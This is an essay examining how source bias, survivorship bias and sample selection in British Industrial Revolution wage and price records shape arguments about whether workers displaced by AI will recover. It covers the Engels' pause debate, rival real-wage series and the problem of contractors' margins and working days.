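# How Biased Historical Records Distort Forecasts of AI's Effects on Workers

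## What is claimed about displaced workers, and the history it rests on

During the Industrial Revolution, between about 1760 and 1850, Britain moved from hand work in cottages and small workshops towards machines, steam power and factories. This eventually made the country far richer, but along the way it wiped out trades that had supported many families. Writers who forecast how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect workers often argue about this history and draw opposite lessons from it.

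Some find the historical record reassuring. Beck (2026) argues in The Washington Times that it refutes warnings of mass unemployment, because the Luddites broke textile machines in 1811 out of fear for their livelihoods, yet within decades the textile industry employed more people than ever. Lichtenberg (2026), in *BofA throws cold water on AI apocalypse panic*, reports a similarly reassuring figure from Bank of America, that 60% of today's jobs did not exist in 1940. The International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2025) published a more careful version of the argument, that two hundred years of new technology have not led to ever-rising unemployment.

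Others answer with "Engels' pause", the economic historian Robert Allen's name for the decades from roughly 1790 to 1840, when British output per head grew while real wages (money pay divided by an index of the cost of living) barely rose. The phrase has spread widely. The think tank ITIF, in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025), complains that even the techno-optimist James Pethokoukis used it in the Washington Post to warn of a repeat. ITIF replies that many economic historians think wages rose much sooner. The pause was the theme of a seminar in China in October 2026, according to Eastmoney's *AI时代别让“恩格斯停顿”重演* (2026). Slugger O'Toole published *Artificial Intelligence and the Engels’ Pause* (2026) a month later.

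In *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?*, which the Financial Times published in June 2026, the columnist Sarah O'Connor describes an argument that keeps repeating. One person says the Industrial Revolution raised real wages and created jobs, another cites Engels' pause, and the first responds with a different wage series that shows a different result. O'Connor thinks both sides are relying on the wrong evidence, for three reasons. The data are patchy and unreliable. Britain then had no universal suffrage, legal trade unions or modern welfare state, so even an agreed account of wages in that period would be a poor guide to wages now. Most important to her, wages and job counts leave out how deeply the nature of work changed, for better and for worse.

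O'Connor draws on the historian E. P. Thompson for that last objection. He wrote in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) that some of the bitterest conflicts of the period were over issues "not encompassed by cost-of-living series". O'Connor takes these issues to be health, hours, child labour, security and independence. Thompson's own list, which includes "justice", independence, security and the family economy, leans more towards rights and custom. He cites potters who in the early 1830s fought the truck system, under which employers paid in goods instead of money, and textile workers who campaigned for a ten-hour day. He also cites the great coal strike of 1831 in the north-east, which was over security of employment, child labour and "tommy shops", the employers' own stores.

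O'Connor sees the same pattern in today's fights over environmental costs, intellectual property and children's use of chatbots. She notes that when the AI company Anthropic interviewed 80,000 users of its chatbot, they worried about jobs, but also about autonomy and the decay of their own thinking. The economists Acemoglu and Johnson warn in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that AI may raise average productivity while making the remaining jobs worse.

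O'Connor would rather look at other sources. One is the novels of the time, which Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab recommends for showing how change felt to workers. Another is Benjamin Schneider's research on hand spinners, mostly women, who did not necessarily get the jobs that the new machines created. O'Connor closes with Sissy, the schoolgirl in Dickens's *Hard Times*. When her teacher asks whether a nation with fifty million pounds is prosperous, Sissy says she can't know until she knows who has the money and whether any of it is hers.

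Sissy's question is about distribution, which figures can in principle measure. O'Connor's argument is therefore much stronger against averages than against data. Incomplete data are still useful to a forecaster who knows in which direction the gaps bias the result. Novels have gaps too. Thompson pointed out that nearly all the classic contemporary accounts deal with cotton, mostly in Lancashire, and that *Hard Times* belongs to the same tradition.

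### Four versions of the claim

The smooth-adjustment claim, as it is called here, is that workers who lose their jobs to new technology soon find comparable work. It has at least four versions, which need different evidence. People disagree about it partly because they use the same sentence for different versions.

1. Total employment recovers. The economy ends up with as many jobs as before, or more. Census counts and unemployment rates can test this.
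2. Later cohorts do as well. People who start work after the change, among them the *entrants* who would have joined the old trade but for the technology, earn as much as earlier generations did. Wages and occupations by generation can test this.
3. The displaced people themselves recover. These are the *incumbents*, who were already in the trade when the technology arrived. Testing this takes records that follow the same person over time.
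4. Their households and towns recover. This takes family incomes and local records, since a husband's new job may not replace what his wife used to earn, and a town may lose its trade for good.

Writers switch from one version of the claim to another, usually without noticing. Beck writes that people are remarkably adept at finding new work, but supports this claim about individuals with headcounts for whole industries. Bank of America's 60% figure measures the mix of jobs and does not show who filled them. QOSHE's *Every automation wave in history created more jobs than it destroyed* (2026) reports that farming's share of the US workforce fell from about 41% in 1900 to 2% in 2000, then treats "displaced agricultural workers and their descendants" as one group. That group includes both a farmhand who lost his job in 1930 and his granddaughter who took an office job in 1970, and she could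 do well even if he never worked steadily again.

The versions can differ widely, as in Britain, where total employment grew but the hand-loom weavers, a very large group, did not recover. The number of Britons in work rose from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860, according to The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026), and unemployment generally stayed modest. Meanwhile, the weavers' wages collapsed as the power loom spread. MIT Stone Center (2026) recounts how the economist David Ricardo, who had believed that machines must benefit workers, changed his mind after watching this happen. Thompson counts 213,000 weavers still working in cotton in 1833, more than all the adults in British textile mills, and describes them as close to starvation.

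(The headcount flatters even the first version a little. The population of Great Britain grew from 10.5 million to 18.1 million between 1801 and 1841, and a bigger population will hold more jobs under almost any conditions.)

### Britain from 1760 to 1850

By its traditional dates, the Industrial Revolution lasted two generations, and Mokyr (2021) says it was not an "event". James Watt's inventions of the 1760s to 1780s made steam engines efficient enough to power factories, and the cotton mill broke through around 1780. Landowners enclosed common land on a large scale from 1760 to 1820, and villagers lost their rights to use it. Britain fought France for most of the years from 1793 to 1815, and food prices sometimes soared. MIT Stone Center dates the spread of the power loom to between 1800 and 1820, though Thompson's count for 1833 suggests that the spread was still far from complete. The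 Luddite attacks took place from 1811 to 1813.

Prices fell sharply in 1820 and 1821, after the wars. Trade union activity surged in the early 1830s, and a long depression lasted from 1837 to 1842. A railway boom began in 1843 and ended in another slump in 1847. Even in cotton, factory workers remained a minority for about half a century after the first mills opened. Thompson compares the male cotton spinner of 1830 to a Coventry car worker of the 1960s, since neither was typical of working men in his time.

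About three quarters of the growth in British income per person between 1760 and 1860 came after 1830. In figures reproduced by Econlib, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts put income per person, in 1970 US dollars, at about $400 in 1760, $430 in 1800, $500 in 1830 and $800 in 1860.

### Optimists and pessimists

The argument over what the industrial revolution did to workers began while it was happening. *The Standard of Living debate and Britain's industrial revolution* (Koot, 2012) traces it to an exchange between the poet Robert Southey and the historian Thomas Macaulay. The most famous early indictment, Friedrich Engels's *Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845), describes country weavers living quietly on their smallholdings until machinery "robbed" them of their trade and they had to look for work in the towns. Engels knew the Manchester slums of the 1840s at first hand,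 but much of the contented weavers' world in his opening pages was gone before he was born.

Later historians split into optimists, who date the rise in workers' living standards early in industrialisation, and pessimists, who date it late. The economic historian John Clapham began the statistical phase of the debate in 1926. He attacked the "legend that everything was getting worse" and argued that, after prices fell in 1820–21, wages in general bought more than they had before the wars with France.

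J. L. Hammond, who with his wife Barbara had written the best-known pessimist histories, found an error in Clapham's average farm wage. Clapham had averaged the counties without weighting them by population. Suppose one county pays 9 shillings a week to 3,000 labourers and another pays 13 shillings to 1,000. The unweighted average is 11 shillings, although the average labourer earns 10. Hammond showed that 60% of the labourers lived in counties that paid below Clapham's "national average", and Clapham conceded the point. An error like this inflates the level of pay, but it distorts the trend only if the pay gap between counties or the distribution of labourers across them changes. By 1947 the Hammonds, in turn, accepted that earnings had probably risen, and they looked for the causes of discontent outside economics.

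T. S. Ashton reopened the question in 1949 and concluded from limited evidence, mainly the prices of basic goods, that real wages rose after 1820. Thompson noticed that in Ashton's own price table for Oldham and Manchester, a poor family's diet cost almost as much in 1831 as in 1791, and that Ashton gave no wage table to compare with it. Ashton guessed that more workers had shared in the gains than had not. Five years later, *Capitalism and the Historians*, a volume by Hayek, Ashton and colleagues, reported general agreement that most workers had gained substantially. Thompson found no new evidence from the intervening years to support the stronger claim.

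Eric Hobsbawm, a Marxist, replied in 1957 that the wage evidence was inconclusive. He looked instead at unemployment and food, and found that the number of cattle and sheep slaughtered at various markets had not kept up with population before 1840. He concluded that a marked rise in living standards between the early 1790s and the early 1840s was "extremely improbable". Stedman Jones, in *Labouring Men*, found that conclusion plausible but called the meat figures ambiguous. Max Hartwell's objection was sharper. New markets were opening, so sales at the old ones could lag while people ate as much as ever. He also pointed to goods that workers could not have bought before 1820, such as cheap cotton clothing and popular periodicals.

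Hartwell's main point, however, was theoretical. If income per person is rising, it takes an implausibly large jump in inequality or unemployment to leave workers poorer. Clark Nardinelli gives the arithmetic in Econlib's *Industrial Revolution and the Standard of Living*, and the strength of the point depends on the length of the period. Between 1760 and 1860 income per person doubled, while the share going to the poorer 65% of the population fell from about 29% to 25%. Their real income therefore rose by a factor of 2 × 25/29, or about 1.72. But from 1790 to 1840 income per person grew by only about 0.3% a year, or about 16% over the fifty years. If the century's whole rise in inequality happened in that period, the poorer 65% gained nothing, because the fall in their share to 25/29, or 86%, of its starting level would have cancelled the growth.

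Nobody can say with confidence that it did. Griffin (2018) says in *Diets, Hunger and Living Standards During the British Industrial Revolution* that historians know "next to nothing" about the distribution of wealth in the period.

Thompson entered this debate in 1963 and thought much of it futile. The choice of dates could decide which side seemed right, since 1780 to 1830 favours the pessimists and 1800 to 1850 the optimists. He accepted that average material standards improved slightly between 1790 and 1840, but argued that people experienced the period as a catastrophe. Coal miners' real wages rose, but longer and harder work wore men out before they were forty. He objected that statisticians kept inferring happiness from tea and sugar consumption, while social historians kept inferring falling consumption from evidence of misery.

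His evidence is also slanted. He worked from radical newspapers, pamphlets and Home Office files, including informers' reports. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books questioned how much an articulate, politically active minority can reveal about a whole class.

According to Koot, most economists sided with the optimists by the 1970s, while the pessimists Thompson and Hobsbawm had the wide readership. Neither camp was arguing mainly about displaced workers. Ashton believed that most workers gained, yet he put the hand-loom weavers among the masses who spent nearly everything on bare necessities, so a rise in average living standards is weak evidence that displaced workers recovered. A flat average is also weak evidence that machines hurt anyone. Ashton (1949), in *The Standard of Life of the Workers in England, 1790–1830*, separated what happened to living standards from what the factories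 did to them, since war, tariffs and rapid population growth could drag wages down while factory work pushed them up.

### Three ways the record can mislead

Source bias is error that arises because clerks, employers and writers recorded some people, trades or payments more often than others, or because archives preserved only some records. For example, Griffin notes that wage data mostly measure money paid to adult men. Readers can also introduce bias. Clapham admitted that he had taught for years from a marked copy of Arthur Young's *Travels in France*, and found on rereading it that he had marked the wretched Frenchmen and passed over many of the prosperous ones.

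Survivorship bias is the error that comes from seeing only the people, firms or episodes that lasted. A history of cotton employers based on the firms still trading in 1850 would miss the "little masters". These were small spinning employers, and a Manchester spinner wrote in 1818 that steam-powered rivals had ruined them. Thompson complained that his fellow historians remembered the causes that won and forgot "the losers themselves".

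Sample selection, the process that determines who enters a dataset, biases results when it depends on the outcome being studied. A wage series includes only people who earn wages. A weaver who loses his employer and barely earns a living working for himself drops out of the series just as his income falls, and the average wage of those who remain may rise.

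## Real wage series and why they disagree

Nobody calculated an average wage or a cost-of-living index in Britain in 1800, so historians have built both from parish accounts, hospital bills, guild records and early censuses. Their estimates of real wage growth between 1780 and 1840 range from about an eighth to nearly a half, and most of that gap comes from a few choices they made.

### Building an index

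A real wage series starts with the money wages in each trade, weighted by the trade's number of workers. Suppose farm labourers, 60% of a country's workers, earn 10 shillings a week, and builders, the other 40%, earn 15. The average wage is 12 shillings. If labourers earn 13 shillings and builders 22.5 some decades later, and the shares stay the same, the average rises 40%, to 16.8 shillings.

To adjust wages for prices, the historian decides what a typical family bought, finds a price for each item at both dates, and weights the items by their share of spending. Say food takes 60% of the budget and rises by 40%, rent takes 20% and rises by 25%, and clothing takes 20% and falls by 20%. The cost of living rises by 24 + 5 − 4, or 25%. Dividing the wage ratio of 1.40 by 1.25 gives 1.12, a real wage gain of 12%.

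A second historian uses the same wages and weights, but takes food prices from another town, where they rose by only 20%, and uses a clothing price series with more cotton in it, which fell by 60%. Both historians' arithmetic is correct, but with the second set of prices the cost of living rises by 12 + 5 − 12, or 5%, and the real gain is 33%.

Average wages can also rise because workers change trades. If a fifth of all workers moved from farming to building between the two dates, the new average would be 18.7 shillings, 56% above the old one, although neither trade's pay rose by more than 50%.

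### A doubling and a plateau

The optimists got their strongest modern numbers in 1983, when Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson published a new estimate from a larger body of data. They concluded that workers' material gains after 1820 were even bigger than earlier optimists had claimed, and that this held after allowing for health and environment. They thought the pessimists should focus their case on 1750–1820 instead. According to Econlib, their real wage index for blue-collar workers doubled between 1819 and 1851.

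Feinstein (1998), in *Pessimism Perpetuated*, made new estimates of pay and prices for male and female manual workers and found that real wages stayed nearly flat. He estimated that the average working-class family's standard of living was less than 15% higher in the 1850s than in the 1780s.

That figure is for families, and unlike a plain wage index it corrects for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of urban life. The first two corrections can matter a great deal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that real full-time pay rises by 30%, unemployment goes from 4% to 8%, and each earner supports 4.4 people instead of 4. Multiplying 1.30 by 0.92/0.96 and dividing by 1.1 gives 1.13, a gain of 13%, which is less than half the rise in pay. The correction for dependants is right for a study of living standards but misleading as a measure of what machines did, because larger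 families would have stretched a wage with or without the machines.

Output data are strong evidence against the doubling of real wages in Lindert and Williamson's index. *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2020) uses figures in which output per worker rose by only a third between 1820 and 1850, and labour received about 59% of national income at the start. If all workers' real pay had doubled, labour's share would have reached roughly 89%, which is implausibly high. The test is rough because the index covers only blue-collar workers. The doubling would be more plausible if productivity had grown by 1.3% a year between 1800 and 1830, as Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated, but Crafts regards that older estimate as much too high.

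### Where Clark and Feinstein part

The leading optimistic series since then comes from the economic historian Gregory Clark, who developed it in a run of articles from 2001, including one in 2005 on the condition of the English working class. As Clark (2018) explains in *Average Earnings and Retail Prices, UK, 1209-2017*, the series uses the day wages of only three groups of men: farm workers, coal miners and building workers. Builders' wages stand in for wages in the rest of industry and services. Clark also assumes a 300-day working year throughout, which he admits is contentious.

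Clark's reliance on builders' wages makes little difference to the money-wage series. Feinstein used many more sectors, including cotton, yet the two series move almost together after 1820. From the 1770s to the 1860s, Clark's series rises only 9% more than Feinstein's.

The big differences between the real wage series fall between 1795 and 1815 and come mainly from farm wages. Feinstein relied on a farm wage series that the statistician Arthur Bowley published in 1898, but worried about "the absence of a reliable benchmark between 1795 and 1824". Clark built a new series to replace Bowley's. The choice of series matters much more for comparisons that start or end during the French wars than for comparisons of the 1780s with the 1850s.

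The main disagreement is over prices. In *Pessimism preserved* (2007), Robert Allen examined the weights and price series behind Clark's and Feinstein's indices. He thought some of Clark's changes were improvements but many were not, so he combined the best parts of each index. The combined index was much closer to Feinstein's.

Bread is the best-known item in dispute. Before 1815, a law called the assize set how many loaves a London baker had to make from a given amount of flour. Clark found that bread sold for about 8% less than it cost to make around 1790, and that the price of bread quickly rose by nearly 10% relative to cost after the assize ended. He inferred that the quality of the loaf had changed. He replaced recorded bread prices with estimates calculated from the prices of wheat, labour, fuel, salt and candles.

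This removes a price rise from the index and so makes real wages grow faster. Allen objected that Clark's first calculation gave wheat too large a share of the baker's costs, at 92%. Clark's second calculation, from the London assize, put the share at 81%. Wheat bread makes up about 15% of Clark's index after 1820, so even a 20% error in its price would move the whole index by only 3%. For a poor family that spent 30% of its budget on bread, the error would be nearly 6%.

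The choice of rent series affects the timing of real wage growth more than the total. Clark's rents come from the Charity Commission's records of new lettings, whereas Feinstein's cover the assessed value of all houses. During inflation, new tenants pay more than existing ones, so Clark's rents rise first. Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, points out that the two series show virtually the same increase from 1770 to 1860. High rents in the war years lower Clark's real wage estimates for those years, which makes the later recovery look faster.

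Clothing could matter more than either. Clark gives it 12% of spending after 1820. If one historian thinks clothing halved in price and another thinks its price did not change, their cost-of-living indices will differ by about 8%. The price change each historian finds depends largely on when they replace wool with cheap cotton in the basket.

The results also depend on whose spending the basket represents. Clark's basket covers all earners, including the middle class, so personal services such as domestic servants make up 10% of it after 1820. Servants' pay tends to rise with other wages, so including them probably makes his index less optimistic. He also includes gas lighting, which by the 1850s cost about a sixth as much as the same light from candles. Few poor homes had gas, though Clark argues that the poor benefited from it in streets, shops and pubs.

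Horrell (2023), in *Household consumption and the consumer price index, England, 1260-1869*, changed the basket over time. She drew up budgets for a labouring family of five at eight dates over six centuries, using sources that included the diets of people in institutions and the value of stolen clothes in court records. She used each budget to weight prices in the years around it, then chained the results into one index. Changing the basket made little difference for most of those centuries, because nearly everything a family bought depended on farm prices, which rose and fell together. From the later eighteenth century, her index diverges from those with a fixed basket. Families were buying tea, sugar and printed cottons, and a fixed basket overstates inflation when people can switch to goods that have become relatively cheap.

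That is a reason to think the fixed-basket series are somewhat too pessimistic. But a family that gives up bread for potatoes because it can no longer afford bread also appears in a changing basket as a family that has switched.

### Engels' pause as a gap between two series

Engels' pause is a gap between a wage series and an output series, and either can be wrong. Allen compared output per worker, which rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, with Feinstein's real wage index, which rose 12%. Over the next sixty years, wages rose 123% and output per worker rose 90%. The early output estimates came from Crafts and Knick Harley. Crafts had estimated national output for only five years (1760, 1780, 1801, 1831 and 1860), and Allen interpolated the years between.

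Crafts has since corrected both figures in the comparison. He finds that output per worker rose by 39% by Allen's own method, not 46%. The 12% rise in real wages comes from Feinstein's original index, but Allen's analysis combines Feinstein's money wages with Allen's own prices, which gives 18%. With both corrections, output per worker rose by about 18% relative to real wages, rather than about 30%.

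Two more estimates widen the range. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues published yearly output figures in 2015. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal wages*, built an income series from workers hired by the year instead of by the day. Crafts gives the growth that each implies:

| Measure | Growth, 1780 to 1840 |
|---|---|
| Real wages: Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages: Feinstein's pay, Allen's prices | 18% |
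| Real wages: Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages: Clark's 2010 version | 46.5% |
| Output per worker: Allen's method, corrected | 39% |
| Output per worker: Broadberry and colleagues | 38% |

The output estimates now agree closely, partly because they share sources, but the wage estimates differ by a factor of almost four. The pause nearly vanishes with Humphries and Weisdorf's wages and reverses with Clark's. Allen still found a pause when he tried an earlier version of Clark's index, but it was milder. Crafts says in a footnote that he sees no good reason to prefer the two higher wage series, but he does not argue the point. 12% looks more like the bottom of the plausible range than the middle, given Horrell's finding about fixed baskets.

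The choice of dates matters as much here as it did in the older debate. With Feinstein's pay and Allen's prices, real wages in 1820 were 12% above their 1770 level, and output per worker was 16% above. By 1840 the figures were 27% and 44%, and by 1850 they were 49% and 54%. On this evidence, wages lagged output per worker mostly in the 1820s and 1830s, when the gap was substantial, and had largely caught up by 1850. That is a long lag for a worker in mid-career, but much shorter than the half century usually quoted.

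### Profits, capital and the growth of population

Allen attributes the pause to a shortage of capital. In his model, new techniques have the same effect as adding workers, which increases the need for tools, workshops, houses and streets. Labour could not easily replace this capital. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at about 0.2, so if capital becomes 10% more expensive relative to labour, firms cut the capital they use per worker by only about 2%.

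Owners of capital could therefore earn more from it, and the profit rate rose from nearly 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% in the middle of the nineteenth. Workers on average saved nothing. Allen estimates that capitalists saved about 20% of their profits and landlords about 14% of their rents, so investment depended on who received the income:

investment ÷ output = 0.196 × profits' share + 0.138 × rents' share

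If profits and rents each take 20% of national income, investment comes to 6.7% of output. If profits take 40% and rents 10%, it comes to 9.2%. In this account, the shift towards profits financed the capital that ended the pause. Around mid-century, the capital stock caught up with the new techniques, and wages began to rise with productivity.

Allen then changed one thing in the model at a time. When he held productivity growth at its pre-industrial rate, there was no growth and no rise in inequality. When he held population constant, output still rose and the lag in wages almost disappeared.

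Allen's model matches the timing of British wages well. He treats this as independent support because he set the model up without using income shares for the years between 1770 and 1860. But he did use labour's share at both ends, 68% in 1770 and 58% in 1860, so the model can't be evidence that the share fell by ten points.

Crafts thinks labour's share hardly fell, because a worker's living standard depends on wages relative to the price of bread and rent, while an employer's costs depend on wages relative to the price of what he sells. The price of British exports, above all cotton goods, was falling fast, so wages could rise a good deal relative to the price of cloth while buying only a little more bread.

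The choice of price index changes the calculation of labour's share, which equals the wage measured in output prices divided by output per worker. Crafts starts from 55.8% in 1800. By 1840 the wage in output prices had risen by 34% and output per worker by 26%, so labour's share was 55.8 × 1.34/1.26, or about 59%. Wages measured in consumer prices rose by only 16%, and using them instead makes the share appear to fall to about 51%.

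Allen had anticipated part of this objection. He repeated his calculation in current prices, so that no price index could distort the shares, and still found that labour's share fell from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. But he used national income figures adapted from Deane and Cole. His own later work supports Crafts. In 2019 Allen estimated incomes from social tables, which are contemporary lists of how many families were in each class and what they earned, and found that labour's share was 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846.

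On balance, the evidence supports Crafts's view of the share, but it is not precise enough to settle the last few percentage points. If money wages grew 10% less than he assumes, his figure for 1840 falls by about six percentage points and the apparent gain since 1800 becomes a loss.

He also does not deny that profits grew. In Crafts's figures, profits rose from 17% of national income in 1770 to 31% in 1860, while land rents fell from 22% to under 9%. Industrialists gained mostly at the expense of landlords, which is compatible with a slow rise in real wages.

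Allen and Crafts agree more closely about population. Crafts notes that population growth tripled, from about 0.36% a year before 1770 to 1.13% over the next fifty years. He calculates that before industrialisation, an increase this large would have cut real wages by about 25%, but they rose by 12%. Crafts and Mills (2023), in *Considering the counterfactual*, estimate that the population could grow by 0.4% a year without lowering wages before 1760, and by 1.5% afterwards. Crafts (2021), in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, suggests that slow wage growth may even count as a good outcome.

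Ashton's distinction between living standards and the effect of the factories also applies to the pause. Part of the pause reflects a population boom, and few forecasters expect one to accompany AI.

### Whether there was much to share

In *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (University of Sussex, 2021), Crafts rejects the widespread idea that Britain's experience shows how a general-purpose technology, one with uses across the whole economy, can badly harm workers' living standards. Productivity grew too slowly to support that conclusion. Crafts estimates that steam added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1800 and 1830, and 0.4 points between 1850 and 1870. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13% of workers.

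ITIF made the same argument more bluntly in December 2025, saying there was not enough new output for either workers or owners to capture. It also blamed bad harvests and debt from the Napoleonic Wars. Its article contained no new wage data. The productivity figures come from Crafts, as ITIF (2020) shows in an earlier note on his paper.

The argument is right about the first fifty years. Growth of a little under 0.4% a year from 1770 to 1830 adds up to about 25% over six decades, which left little to share. But ITIF's earlier note compares wages and output only up to 1820, just before the gap between them widened. In the 1830s alone, output per worker rose by about 15% and real wages by 11%, so wages still lagged when there was more to share.

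ITIF also quotes Lindert and Williamson on the large gains after 1820, but then cites Crafts's productivity figures, which are too low to allow gains on that scale. It does not mention Feinstein.

Crafts's point is only partly reassuring, because if Britain's productivity grew too slowly to test what happens when a technology spreads fast, it also can't show that workers soon share the gains. Crafts expects AI to raise productivity sooner than steam or electricity did. Allen's model would then give some cause for worry, since faster technical progress shifts income towards profits as long as capital is scarce and hard to replace with labour. Whether capital will be scarce in that sense depends on data centres and power supplies, so it can't be determined from British wage data.

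### Whose pay the average describes

None of these series follows a person from one job to the next. In Clark's table the average male day wage rises by 121% between the 1770s and the 1850s, while farming's share of male workers falls from 56% to 25%. Had that share and coal mining's stayed at their levels of the 1770s, the same wages would have produced a rise of only 92%. About a quarter of the increase therefore comes from the movement of labour into better-paid sectors. (Even the 56% is partly guesswork, because Clark has no direct figure between the 1650s and 1813 and fills the gap with a formula.)

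This movement was a real gain for many entrants, such as a farm labourer's son who became a bricklayer, but it need not have helped his father. Crafts, using Allen's social tables, reports that lower-middle-class families grew from 8.6% of all families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846, which is also a gain for later cohorts. He calls the effect of mechanisation devastating for some workers, especially handloom weavers, though labour's share held steady in his figures. Clark's wage index could not reflect the weavers' ruin because it does not include them.

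The direction of the error therefore depends on which workers the smooth-adjustment claim is about. The popular comparison of 46% with 12% makes the past look worse than it was for later cohorts. A rising average makes it look better than it was for displaced workers, and even Clark's 46.5% doesn't show that a weaver in 1820 found comparable work.

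## Recorded pay and the days people worked

Most British wage series are based on entries in old account books that give a price for a day's work. One entry, from Greenwich Hospital in December 1700, lists 20 days' work by a man named William Loggans at 2 shillings and 6 pence a day, or £2 10s in all. (A pound was 20 shillings, and a shilling was 12 pence.) To treat this as Loggans's pay, a historian has to assume that he received the full sum. To estimate his income for the year, the historian also has to guess how many days he worked in the other eleven months, and both the assumption and the guess can be badly wrong.

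### What the contractor charged

Loggans worked for Edward Strong, a mason whose family billed the hospital for about £5,000 a year, and the entry comes from one of Strong's bills. Stephenson (2016), in *Real contracts and mistaken wages*, found in the building accounts that the big London institutions had stopped hiring most of their builders directly by about the middle of the seventeenth century. They used contractors, who hired the men, charged the client a rate for each man's day and kept the difference between that rate and the man's wage. Historians had long read the contractors' bills as lists of wages. Elizabeth Gilboy copied out many of the London rates in the early 1930s, and both Feinstein and Allen later used her figures.

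The difference had to cover contractors' costs as well as their profit. Clients at Westminster and Greenwich typically paid 15 to 30 months late, and Greenwich cut Strong's day bills by an average of 15%. Contractors also paid for overseers, measurers, rent and tools. Stephenson estimates all these costs at 19.5% to 26% of a bill, or about 30% to 36% with a modest profit. She concludes that London builders received 20% to 30% less than the standard series show, which means the recorded rates were 25% to 43% higher than the men's pay.

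Direct evidence of what contractors paid their workers is rare. In 1711 Richard Jennings, a carpentry contractor at St Paul's Cathedral, told an inquiry that he received 15 shillings a week for each carpenter and paid the carpenter 11 on average, which is 27% less. Stephenson's best source is the day books of William Kempster, a mason contractor on the same site. His masons earned a median of 26 pence a day in years when the standard London series gives 31 to 36 pence, an average shortfall of about 21%.

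Kempster's margin explains only part of that 21% gap. He charged the cathedral 30 pence for a mason's day and kept 4 pence, or 13%, on the median man. The rest of the gap arises because other London contractors charged more than he did, and their pay books are lost. Stephenson's 32% shortfall for labourers has a similar problem, because it compares what the cathedral paid its own labourers with what contractors charged elsewhere. Clark already deducts 10% for overheads from builders' wages before 1815, which is close to Kempster's 13%. In the abstract of the published version, *'Real' wages?* (2017), Stephenson calls pay "substantially below current estimates" and gives no percentage. A deduction of 10% to 30% seems reasonable, but there is too little evidence to narrow the range much further.

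Stephenson mainly disputed Allen's argument that high British wages and cheap coal gave employers a reason to invent labour-saving machines. On her figures, labour in London cost more than in the Netherlands only after 1785, when British employers had already begun to mechanise. By Stephenson's account, Allen's published response still relied on day rates but also used piece rates, which pay for the amount of work done. Piece rates matter because clients priced most building work by the measure. Day work made up less than 5% of the mason Edward Tufnell's bills to Westminster Abbey in 1712, and a fast worker on piece rates might earn more than any day rate suggests. In *Mistaken wages*, Stephenson (2018) accepted that Allen's use of piece rates was significant, but denied that it was enough to sustain the high-wage argument.

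They still disagree about whether English wages were high by European standards. The answer depends partly on how much builders earned from piecework, and partly on whether foreign wage records contain similar hidden margins. Stephenson thinks they mostly don't, because Amsterdam was still hiring builders directly in the 1760s, but she admits that the foreign archives need the same kind of study. *The Pay of Labourers and Unskilled Men on London Building Sites, 1650–1770* (Stephenson, 2018) also argues that the recorded "labourers" were semi-skilled, and that unskilled men often earned little more than half the usual figure.

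When measuring wage growth during industrialisation, whether the contractors' margin changed matters more than its size. Suppose the records show 30 pence a day in 1780 and 45 in 1840, a rise of 50%. If contractors kept 20% at both dates, pay rose from 24 pence to 36, also 50%. But if they kept 20% in 1780 and the 1840 figure comes from a genuine wage book, pay rose from 24 pence to 45, or 88%, and the records understate much of the growth. Stephenson cites research that found a 20% mark-up in the nineteenth century too, which favours the first case, but her own pay books end in 1709. In a 2017 blog post, *On archives, macroeconomics and labour markets*, she wrote that "most things" people know about wages between 1650 and 1800 are wrong. That may be fair for the level of builders' pay, but she has much less evidence about its growth.

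### How long was the working year?

Allen and many others estimate annual income by multiplying a day rate by 250 days, the equivalent of a modern five-day week with two weeks' holiday. At 20 pence a day, a worker would earn £20 16s 8d a year. If he worked 330 days at the same rate, he would earn £27 10s, or 32% more.

Optimists and pessimists can both cite this man. His family can buy nearly a third more, but he gave up 80 days of rest for it, and an hour of his labour buys no more than before. Neither side is mistaken, because income is the right measure of what a household could consume, while the day rate is the better measure of what the labour market offered him. Thompson's coal miners, who earned more and wore out before they were forty, also fit both descriptions.

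Some evidence suggests that the working year lengthened. The economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth used the statements of London court witnesses, who mentioned when they had started and stopped work. He estimated that people worked about 208 days a year in the 1750s and 306 in 1800, at roughly 11 hours a day. Much of the increase came from work on holy days and on Mondays, which many workers had taken off in the 1750s under the custom of "Saint Monday".

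*Looking for work?* (Stephenson, 2018) found no evidence of Saint Monday at St Paul's half a century earlier. The site opened six days a week almost all year, and Kempster's men averaged 5.2 days in the weeks they worked. This weakens the idea that English workers had always kept Saint Monday until industry ended it, but it doesn't refute Voth's figures, which cover many trades and a later period.

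Kempster's books suggest that men had trouble finding work more often than they chose leisure. Across five separate years, his men worked an average of 113 to 167 days a year. The most a man could work was only about 250 days, because the team worked about 48 weeks a year and a man could keep up 5.2 days a week. Stephenson proposes 180 days as a better general estimate for builders. But Kempster's books cover only the days men worked for him, and at least two of the men had worked for Strong at Greenwich a few months before the books begin. So 180 is probably too low for the total days a man worked in a year, although nobody knows by how much.

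In these books, the 120 men who appear in only one year's records averaged under 13 weeks of work, while the ten who appear in all five years averaged 40. Part of that gap is selection, since Kempster would have kept the men he valued. Still, a man displaced from a steady job has to start again as a new recruit, and new recruits got far fewer weeks. Two masons, Thomas Bayley and Thomas Lutter, earned 26 pence a day in late 1700, then returned after the winter break at 24 pence and stayed at that rate for two years. A day-rate series can show their 8% pay cut but not the half-year another man spent looking for work.

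### Workers on yearly contracts

Humphries and Weisdorf avoided guessing how many days people worked by using the pay of men hired for a whole year. They collected 6,800 such payments made between 1260 and 1850, mostly from estate, farm and household accounts in the Midlands and the south. They left out London, managers and men with specialist training, then used a regression to separate the change in pay over time from differences between regions and types of job.

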